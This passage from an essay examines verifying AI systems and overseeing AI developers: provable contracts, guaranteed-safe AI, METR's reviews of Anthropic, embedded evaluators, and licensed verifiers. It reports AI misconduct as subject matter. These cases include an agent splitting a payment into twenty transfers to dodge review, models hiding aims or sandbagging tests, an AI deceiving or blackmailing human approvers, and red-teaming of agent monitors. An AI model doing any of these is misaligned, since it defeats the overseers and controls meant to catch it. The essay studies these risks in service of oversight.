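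Nexus suggests that hospital patients could verify that their diagnosis came from an approved model, and that a company could link a bias audit to the model it uses. These would be real improvements, but they depend on somebody competent having done the approving or auditing. With minimal regulation, that would often be the developer. The proposals do much to let the people affected verify a guarantee, which is one condition for replacing an institution. They do little to meet the conditions of a complete rule, true inputs and a penalty.

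Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) make a broader criticism in *Don't Trust the Process*. Researchers have to simplify a governance problem to turn it into something a computer can verify, and the paper argues that the field shares simplifying assumptions that nobody has examined properly. It finds systematic fallacies in existing technical approaches and warns that dishonest developers could exploit the resulting loopholes, so that verification produces undeserved trust.

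Proof of reserves shows how that can happen. An exchange that borrows coins for a day passes an honest check of its holdings, and customers may then leave more money with it than they would have without the check. But every rule simplifies, including those regulators write, so simplification alone isn't a reason to reject proofs. Paris and colleagues don't reject them either, but want the field to combine technical and non-technical verification and to involve more disciplines.

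### Verification as a way to enforce rules

Baker and colleagues want verification to assure each party to an agreement that the others are keeping it, so that compliance doesn't put anyone at a disadvantage. Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford study it for much the same purpose. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, applies the idea to companies as well. Leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said slowing AI development collectively would be better, but a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

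To see what verification adds, suppose two companies have agreed to pause some risky research. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for one of the companies.

| | Rival pauses | Rival secretly continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 2 | 1 |

If the company thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will cheat, pausing is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average and continuing is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4. It continues, even though both companies would prefer a joint pause. If inspections and monitoring devices reduce the chance of cheating to 10%, pausing is worth 2.7 and continuing is worth 1.9, so the company pauses.

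Evidence is enough here because the company prefers a joint pause to getting ahead. If getting ahead were worth 4 instead of 2, the company would do better by continuing, whether or not its rival paused. Verification would then help only if some authority penalised companies that cheated. Used this way, verification complements oversight, and critics who reject it as a substitute for oversight have few objections.

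Some supporters go further and argue that a company is effectively admitting wrongdoing if it refuses a check that would protect all its legitimate secrets. This argument has some force when the check is cheap and well tested, but it is weak for AI training because the proposed checks are unfinished and could add millions of dollars to the cost of a training run.

### How a provable contract works

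Omohundro's *Regulating AGI* begins with the weaknesses of liability law, which lets victims sue for the harm a product causes. Omohundro thinks liability law is workable for today's AI but will fail for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can think about as well as people. Lawsuits take years, and a victim has to know whom to sue, but anyone can download an openly available model, modify it on a home computer and use it anonymously. He also expects AGI systems to be able to break into computers and erase the records a court would need.

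His alternative is the provable contract, a generalisation of the smart contract that he developed with the physicist Max Tegmark. A smart contract has to specify what to do in every situation, whereas a provable contract only sets limits, and an AI system may take any action it can prove is within them.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. It would work like this:

1. The company writes a rule in a formal language such as Lean, which is precise enough for a computer to check: no transfer may exceed $10,000.
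2. The agent proposes an action, such as paying $9,900 to account 42.
3. The agent attaches a proof that the action obeys the rule.
4. A separate program, the checker, examines the proof. It releases the money if the proof is valid and otherwise does nothing.

The checker has to run on secure hardware or a blockchain, and it has to control every route to the money. Like other proof checkers, it can be short enough for people to examine thoroughly. Omohundro mentions a 708-line checker for proofs written in the Metamath language.

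In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes a cryptographic version, which he has not yet fully built. It translates a rule into arithmetic, where zero means the rule is obeyed and any positive number means it is broken. Adding the values of two conditions gives zero only if both hold, because neither value can be negative. Multiplying them gives zero if at least one holds.

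Say the agent may pay only accounts 17 and 42, and no more than $10,000 at a time. For a payment to account *r*, the value is:

(*r* − 17)² × (*r* − 42)² + *c*

where *c* is 0 if the amount is within the limit and 1 if it isn't.

| Proposed payment | Account part | Amount part | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9,900 to account 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Released |
| $12,000 to account 42 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Refused |
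| $9,900 to account 43 | 26² × 1² = 676 | 0 | 676 | Refused |

The agent then supplies a short cryptographic proof that the total is zero. For a rule this simple, the bank's software could do the sum itself. A proof is useful when checking would otherwise mean repeating a very long calculation or seeing private data, which Gabbay's certificates can keep hidden.

### Twenty payments of $9,900

The company chose its limit because it wanted a manager to look at large bills. The agent receives an invoice for $198,000. It can't pay this in one transfer, so it makes twenty transfers of $9,900. Each comes with a valid proof, so the checker releases all twenty. The money is gone before any manager has seen the invoice, which is fake.

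The agent needn't have intended any harm. An agent that developers have trained to get bills paid may find this solution simply because it works. The proofs are correct too, as every transfer was under $10,000. The failure is a specification gap, and a better rule can narrow it:

| Rule | Paid on the fake invoice in the first month | What the rule still misses |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer above $10,000 | $198,000 | Split payments |
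| No more than $10,000 to one account in any 30 days | $9,900 | A fraudster who gives twenty account numbers |
| No more than $10,000 to one owner in any 30 days | $9,900 | Hidden ownership, and a further $9,900 every month |
| No more than $10,000 to all suppliers together in any 30 days | $9,900 | Honest bills above the limit go unpaid |

Each improvement also requires more information. The checker needs a complete record of earlier payments to apply the second rule, and it can keep that record itself. The third rule depends on who owns an account, which the checker has to learn from a bank or a company register whose records may be wrong. None of the rules covers whether the goods arrived. An agent that can't transfer money might still sign an expensive contract or guarantee somebody's loan, unless the checker controls those actions too.

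The same problem arises in American law with cash deposits. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and people used to avoid the report by making several smaller deposits. Congress made it a crime to split a deposit for that purpose. A court can infer the purpose from the evidence without a list of every way to split a deposit. The company could similarly forbid splitting payments "to avoid review", but nobody knows how to write that rule as a formula that covers every evasion but excludes a supplier who honestly sends two bills.

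A provable contract handles incomplete rules better than an ordinary smart contract in one respect. The program in the house-sale escrow had to pay somebody on 31 March, whereas a provable contract can refuse any action that lacks a proof. If its drafters forget to permit something useful, the result is usually delay. The contract will still allow harmful actions that they forgot to prohibit.

The strictest rule in the table also caps total payments to suppliers at $10,000 in any 30 days, whatever the agent tries among the actions the checker covers. The best argument for provable contracts may be that they can keep errors small even when their authors haven't foreseen how the errors will happen.

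The checker has to control every route, which is harder to achieve for a whole society than for one company's bank account. A person who runs a modified model at home has no reason to put a checker in front of it. Omohundro accepts that nobody can police everything on the open internet. He suggests that social media sites and software providers could refuse AI models and AI-made content without a reliable record of origin, and that makers of drones and robots could stop AI systems without such a record from controlling their machines. Cloud providers could help to create the records. Some companies would make these checks voluntarily, but a company that didn't could attract the customers the others turned away. A government would probably have to require these checks, inspect the companies and punish those that didn't comply.

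Somebody must also have the power to correct a bad contract. Omohundro proposes "metacontracts", which restrict what other contracts may contain, but people have to write the highest metacontract. Lessig's special court for Ethereum would similarly have needed another court above it.

Omohundro doesn't claim that institutions can disappear. He calls it essential to integrate provable contracts with the legal system, and suggests that a standards body such as America's NIST could write some of these contracts. Under his proposal, software would do much of the work of checking for and preventing violations, while institutions would still make the rules and deal with their failures. Gabbay says even more explicitly that mathematics, logic and cryptography can't close the specification gap, and leaves it to governance and risk management.

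### Can anyone prove that an AI system is safe in the physical world?

Payments are an easy case because they happen inside computers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Omohundro co-authored, extends the idea to systems that act on the physical world. A guaranteed-safe system consists of a world model that predicts what an action could do, a safety specification that defines which results are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the action stays within the specification or puts an upper limit on the chance that it won't.

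In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. The engineers of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software wouldn't make it fail. Their proofs didn't cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

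Dickson also doubts that anyone can build good enough world models or collect the data to run them. Precisely predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the whole body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In 2024 Google researchers finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1,400 terabytes of data. At that rate a whole brain would take 1.4 billion terabytes.

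Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies that a safety proof can use an imprecise model as long as it errs on the side of caution. If a machine is safe below 50 degrees, the model only has to establish that the temperature will stay below 50, not predict it exactly. For a virus, she suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether the virus could get in. A synthesis machine would refuse to make anything that might. Because the model is cautious, this would also block some useful gene therapies.

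Her method would still be a huge scientific undertaking, as she acknowledges, but a much smaller one than simulating a body. It also changes what the proof establishes, so a virus that destroys wheat could pass because it can't infect human cells. A commenter on Dickson's essay pointed to an even narrower proposal, a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. That is easier to specify, but it misses any pathogen that isn't on the list.

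Ammann's other safeguard is a simpler, more cautious backup controller, which takes over if software monitoring the running system detects that events have departed from the model's predictions. The verifier then has to prove only that the advanced system will never get into a state from which the backup can't recover. This suits an electricity grid, where engineers know a lot about safe states, but doesn't help much with a leaked pathogen.

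She also concedes that the approach doesn't seem promising for problems that depend on what particular people do, or for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and critical software. Dickson expects formal verification to keep improving the safety of cars and drones. They disagree mainly about how far the method will spread, and neither offers a proof that a general-purpose AI system will do no harm.

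Dickson's last objection is that people can't tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. He thought the problem was even worse for an internet chatbot, because users couldn't match the proof to the system at the other end. Proofs that an answer came from a particular model, and attestation by secure chips, now partly solve this problem, and Ammann wants to combine such tools with safety proofs. But Dickson is still largely right that somebody has to inspect physical machines.

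### Cheaper proofs and the people who write the rules

In 2024 Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected little help with models and specifications until superintelligence arrived, which he thought would be too late. AI has since become much better at proofs. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an AI agent, CryptoProver, that took 11.4 hours to verify a cryptographic library. The library's developers had reported spending five months on their own verification. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the five months is calendar time and people had already given the agent its main specifications, a trusted library and an order for the proofs. Still, the labour of writing proofs is no longer a good reason to dismiss Omohundro's proposal.

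CryptoProver's result also illustrates the limits of making proofs easier to produce. It establishes that the code meets its human-written specifications, but not that those specifications were adequate, that the cryptography is secure, or that an attacker can't learn secrets from the program's timing.

AI can help with specifications too. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a formal model and to look for surprising cases that the current rules allow. A capable model asked to get around the $10,000 rule would probably propose split payments within seconds. People who write specifications with this help have an advantage over The DAO's programmers, who had to rely on outsiders to volunteer warnings.

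Omohundro hopes that AI will translate ordinary manuals and textbooks into formal rules. He notes that the formal version of a text is usually 4 to 10 times as long, so a 50-page safety manual would become 200 to 500 pages of logic. Somebody has to check that those pages still mean the same thing as the manual. Ammann doesn't want AI to do all of this work, because a model with mistaken or hostile aims could put loopholes into the rules.

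*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) reports a study in which one group of AI models wrote tests for software that another had built. Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the tests were false. In most of these, the AI had decided, without asking, something the specification left open, such as whether to accept passwords containing characters the system can't encode. The researchers' own testing software caused more errors than the AI did, because it wrongly failed a whole category of tests until the AI builder's objections exposed the fault. The low error rate is encouraging, but people still approved the specification, and someone had to decide which side was right when builder and checker disagreed.

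In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI tools that produce verified software but doesn't accept them as a substitute for work on AI safety. He argues that building such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. A developer that built only these tools would lose business to one that didn't limit itself this way, unless a rule restricted both.

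### When a person has to approve each action

Many policymakers want to keep "humans in the loop", which usually means that a person approves an AI system's important decisions. Omohundro considers this ineffective and possibly dangerous. He argues that people think too slowly and take in too little information to control a complex AI system, and that the system could deceive, bribe or blackmail the person whose approval it needs. He proposes that humans instead "define the loop" by writing the contracts and leave the approvals to the checker.

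Crypto's history supports his points about speed and deception. Nobody could have reviewed the Peraire-Bueno brothers' trade in time, and Bybit's employees approved a transaction that attackers had disguised. A manager who approves 300 payments a day may not read the invoices much more carefully than a checker would.

His argument is weaker against other kinds of human review. A court that hears a supplier's complaint six months later doesn't need to keep pace with the agent and can hear from both sides. People who write contracts are also open to manipulation, and a corrupt author can do more damage than a corrupt approver, because one loophole lets through every payment that fits it. But authors have more time, and others can review their work before it takes effect. So there is a good case for moving people from approving payments to writing rules, provided somebody reviews the rules and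 hears the complaints.

### Evidence about a system and permission to use it

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) criticises the use of interpretability research as another technical test. This research examines a model's internal calculations to try to work out how it produces its answers. The paper argues that it provides valuable evidence, particularly for detecting deceptive aims, but should not be the deciding condition for allowing a model to be used in medicine, lending or criminal justice.

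Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons' brains work. Surgeons pass exams, practise under supervision and can lose their licences. Understanding a model also doesn't guarantee control over it. One clinical study found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect information about a hazard inside a model and how well the model's answers reflected it.

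A model can also be good at one task and bad at a similar one. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve a particular management problem correctly. They therefore want institutions to authorise specific uses and not models in general. Each use would have to meet six requirements:

- it stays within a defined field;
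- outsiders can check the results;
- someone monitors it after release;
- a named organisation is responsible for it;
- people it affects can get reasons and appeal;
- there are set conditions for withdrawing permission.

Failing any one of these would block the use, however well it did on the others.

The paper's argument applies to cryptographic proofs, although it isn't aimed at them. Konrad and colleagues classify proof checkers and cryptographic checks as decisive only inside a specified formal system. The company's payment agent would do very well on outside checking, but its proofs don't determine who is responsible for the lost $198,000, how a supplier can challenge a refusal, or how many fake invoices the agent may pay before the company switches it off.

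The all-or-nothing rule is probably too strict. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 62 had documents that included a forward-looking study to monitor the device after release. The rule would withhold permission from the other 630, some of which presumably help patients. A system could also pass on paperwork alone, because a requirement counts as met if it is present and sufficiently documented. DigiNotar's paperwork was in order, so someone would also have to test whether the monitoring and appeals work.

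## Who checks AI developers and who acts on the findings

A few private research organisations now do some of this testing at the largest AI developers. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models and reviews what developers write about their own safety. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, but it has no legal power over any developer.

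### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published 186 pages on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. One part covers misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about this risk, including these three:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, broadly the ability to act without anyone noticing.
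- Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered is very unlikely.
- If a model did turn out to be misaligned, safeguards are at least somewhat likely to limit the harm.

Harm can stay limited even if one of these claims is false, since a model with hostile aims does little damage if it can't act unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

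METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

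The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

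A low risk rating that depends on limited capabilities may not stay accurate for long, because developers keep releasing more capable models. If Anthropic's methods can't detect a higher risk, the next report could repeat the low rating after the risk has risen.

In November METR reviewed the report's section on AI systems that automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. No third body has the authority to settle the disagreement about the threshold.

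METR had far more access for this work than in October, but it could publish less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement of the evidence that is hardest to interpret.

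Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued for much more openness in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She considers companies' safety claims too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists could tell a thorough evaluator from an overly friendly one. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. The November assessment still fell well short of her standard, and evaluators may often have to publish less to get deeper access.

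### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators used to test models mostly when they were finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company developing it long before the public can use it. Apollo cites a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final model couldn't have caught it.

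In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work on their premises. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six members use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools. Anthropic can require redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that the company can no longer veto the team's conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, such as SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

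OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four assessors, each working on a separate question.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Access | Limits on what the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Redactions; statements by employees need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
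| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model and records from that run | Redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good | Six weeks with a handful of models | Redactions; no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers working with OpenAI's staff | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

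Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on every request for more access, though Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

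The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction because, if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, the public will not see the results that matter most. The board committee will see those results, but it belongs to the same organisation as the company under review.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four choices but argues that their access falls short of the September promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

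Gyges (2026) criticised the Anthropic arrangement more harshly, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the terms. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that a financial auditor who had dated or lived with a client would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also argued that METR was understaffed and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR.

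The October terms dealt with the veto but not with this last objection. Anthropic has compared the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and they work for an agency that can impose penalties. Anthropic invited METR voluntarily, and OpenAI's shorter pilots will expire unless OpenAI renews them. A developer that dismissed its assessors would attract a lot of bad publicity, which gives them some protection, but only while customers, employees or politicians care.

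Embedded assessors do find problems. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. An earlier exercise at Anthropic had a similar result. But the developer decides how to respond, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in actual decisions.

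### What a passed test proves about hidden aims

Even a fully independent assessor has to work with the available tests. Most are behavioural: testers give a model tasks, or try to provoke it into misbehaving, and watch what it does. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept that such tests can show that a model has a particular ability, or that its bias stays within set limits. But they argue that the tests can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

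Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that a model without one always passes the tests. How much a pass lowers that chance depends on how well a model with a hidden aim can conceal it.

| Chance that a model with a hidden aim passes | Chance of a hidden aim after a pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 95% | 4.8% |

In the last row the tests have told us almost nothing. Running more of them won't help if the model can recognise them all.

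Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, comparing the access each one's evidence seems to require with the access outside verifiers usually get. They call the difference the audit gap. All seven that they examined most closely had this gap. They gave California's SB 53 their worst rating. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required a third-party safety determination and a way to shut a model down. SB 53 dropped both requirements but still requires developers to provide information about catastrophic risks.

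They suggest that laws should limit the weight given to behavioural evidence, and that verifiers should also be able to study models' internals. One tool for this is the linear probe, a simple detector that looks for a pattern in the numbers inside a model as it works. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, false alarms would be a problem in ordinary use. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe that caught 95% of them would flag 95 deceptive answers and 999 honest ones out of every 100,000, and somebody would have to sort them out. Seth and Sankarapu agree that research on model internals isn't mature enough to close the gap.

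Their ratings assume the access that verifiers usually had in 2024 and 2025, so the ratings are somewhat out of date for Anthropic and OpenAI. Goodfire studies the internals of OpenAI's models, and Transluce can read the models' unedited reasoning. The central argument still applies to METR's October review. METR agreed that the models' limited capabilities kept risk low, but a model might deliberately do badly on tests of those capabilities. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

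### Licensed private verifiers

Several proposals would turn these voluntary arrangements into a licensed profession. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. Dean Ball has argued for a version he calls private governance, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. It would work roughly like this:

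1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as no serious help with biological weapons.
2. It licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs).
3. A developer hires one, which examines its models using its own tools and methods.
4. If the developer passes, it gets a certificate that may help it in court. Under some versions, the verifier reports a dangerous failure to the authorities.

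Supporters of private verification argue that agencies understand advanced AI less well than the companies building it, and that rules written in advance go out of date. They say private verifiers would work more closely with the technology, and that competition would push them to do the job well.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, just as smart-contract developers choose and pay their auditors. Verifiers could then win business by being lenient. Suppose each of five verifiers independently has a 20% chance of being willing to pass a particular unsafe model. A developer that can approach all five has a 67% chance of finding at least one that will pass it (1 − 0.8⁵). If an official assigns the verifier at random, the chance of getting one that will pass it is 20%.

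Defenders have some good answers. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls for licences to include rules on conflicts of interest and financial independence. It also cites an Anthropic policy framework that proposes pooled funding for evaluators and safeguards against shopping for lenient ones. Fathom criticises OpenAI's rival blueprint for letting developers hire their own auditors. Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks, and it concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary certification better.

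I think pooled funding and random assignment would remove most of the payment problem. The harder problem is that the licensing agency must be able to recognise a lax verifier before a disaster, which takes much of the expertise that agencies supposedly lack. Dutch supervisors, for example, relied on DigiNotar's auditor and noticed nothing wrong.

### Insurance as an alternative

AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. A verifier that underestimates a developer's risk still keeps its fee, but an insurer that does so loses its own money, so it has a reason to inspect carefully and charge careless developers higher premiums.

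Oversight by insurers works best for moderate losses. Say a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm, and its policy pays at most $5 billion. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $5 million, so the insurer has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes to base premiums on. A reckless insurer could undercut the others for years and go bankrupt after the first big claim, so a regulator would have to make sure insurers held enough capital.

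The two proposals could work together. Fathom already counts access to insurance among the rewards for passing verification. If the insurer chose the verifier, the company making the choice would lose money when the verifier was wrong.

### Where the American bills stand

| Measure | Main provision | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Federally licensed IVOs oversee advanced models; attorneys general can go to court | Discussion draft, June 2026; replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
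| FRONTIER Act | The largest developers must retain licensed IVOs, which report to federal overseers | Introduced in the House in July 2026; still before Congress in October |
| California SB 813 | Protection from some lawsuits for developers that meet an accredited private body's standards | Failed in 2026 |
| Connecticut's AI law | Voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs; certification helps in court but isn't a complete shield | Enacted in spring 2026 |
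| Virginia's study | A state commission examines the IVO model | Ordered in April 2026 |

If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

The proposals differ most on who may stop a dangerous model. Under the Great American AI Act draft, a verifier would alert the attorneys general of the US and participating states, who could ask a court for an order. OpenAI's blueprint gave the government only an advisory role. Anthropic went furthest, arguing in its framework that the government should be able to block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky.

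A draft Anthropic bill that leaked in October was weaker. It would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden parts of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause on state law.

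### Who could refuse service to an AI developer?

Browser makers could punish certificate authorities without waiting for a legislature, because a certificate that browsers reject is nearly worthless. AI has no equivalent of the browser, but several kinds of organisation supply things developers need.

| Candidate | Power over a developer | Motive to use it | Accountable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | High; they could stop training and internal use | Weak; the developer is a huge customer | Shareholders, and courts if they break a contract |
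| Chip makers | High for future chips, low for chips already delivered | Weak, for the same reason | Shareholders and export regulators |
| Insurers | Low, unless the law requires cover | Strong, up to the policy limit | Insurance regulators and shareholders |
| Large customers | Moderate for released models, almost none for internal use | Mixed | Their own customers and regulators |
| Governments | High within their borders | Mixed | Courts and, in democracies, voters |

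**Cloud providers** come closest to the browser makers' position, because they could cut off a developer's computing within hours. But browser makers gave up little revenue when they dropped a certificate authority. A list of complaints about Anthropic that Mowshowitz reproduces includes deals for $500 billion in computing, and no supplier would readily give up a share of that. Some of the biggest cloud companies have also invested in AI developers, and some build competing models. If a provider did cut off a developer, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was protecting the public or hurting a rival.

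**Chip makers** have less control after they deliver the chips, unless they build in a way to switch them off remotely. Their power may also shrink because, according to the same list, Anthropic has a team designing its own chips.

A hospital group or a bank could refuse to buy any model without a recent independent assessment, and it has a reason to, because it may be liable for what the model does. If enough large customers did this, certification would become a commercial necessity even without a law. But this wouldn't restrain a developer that used a dangerous model only for its own research. Customers can also press developers to accept fewer safeguards. The US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

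That dispute also shows why **governments** are imperfect enforcers. Of the candidates, only a government can fine a developer, order it to stop and seize its equipment without the developer having signed a contract. But it may want the most powerful models for its own army, or worry that strict enforcement will help a foreign competitor. A developer can at least challenge a government's decisions in court, which it could not expect to do if a supplier quietly declined to renew a contract. Letting state attorneys general bring cases, as the June draft would have done, reduces the danger that a reluctant federal government leaves the rules unenforced.

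A law could also have one institution decide what to do and another carry it out. After the Binance theft, token issuers froze the money and a court ruled on what should happen to it. Similarly, a judge could hear a verifier's evidence and order cloud providers to suspend service to a developer. Suspending all service would hurt hospitals and businesses that rely on the developer's existing models, much as removing DigiNotar hurt Dutch notaries. A milder penalty, similar to Chrome's treatment of Entrust, would let the developer keep running its old models but not train or deploy new ones. To enforce such an order, cloud providers would need attestation or similar evidence of which programs the developer was running.
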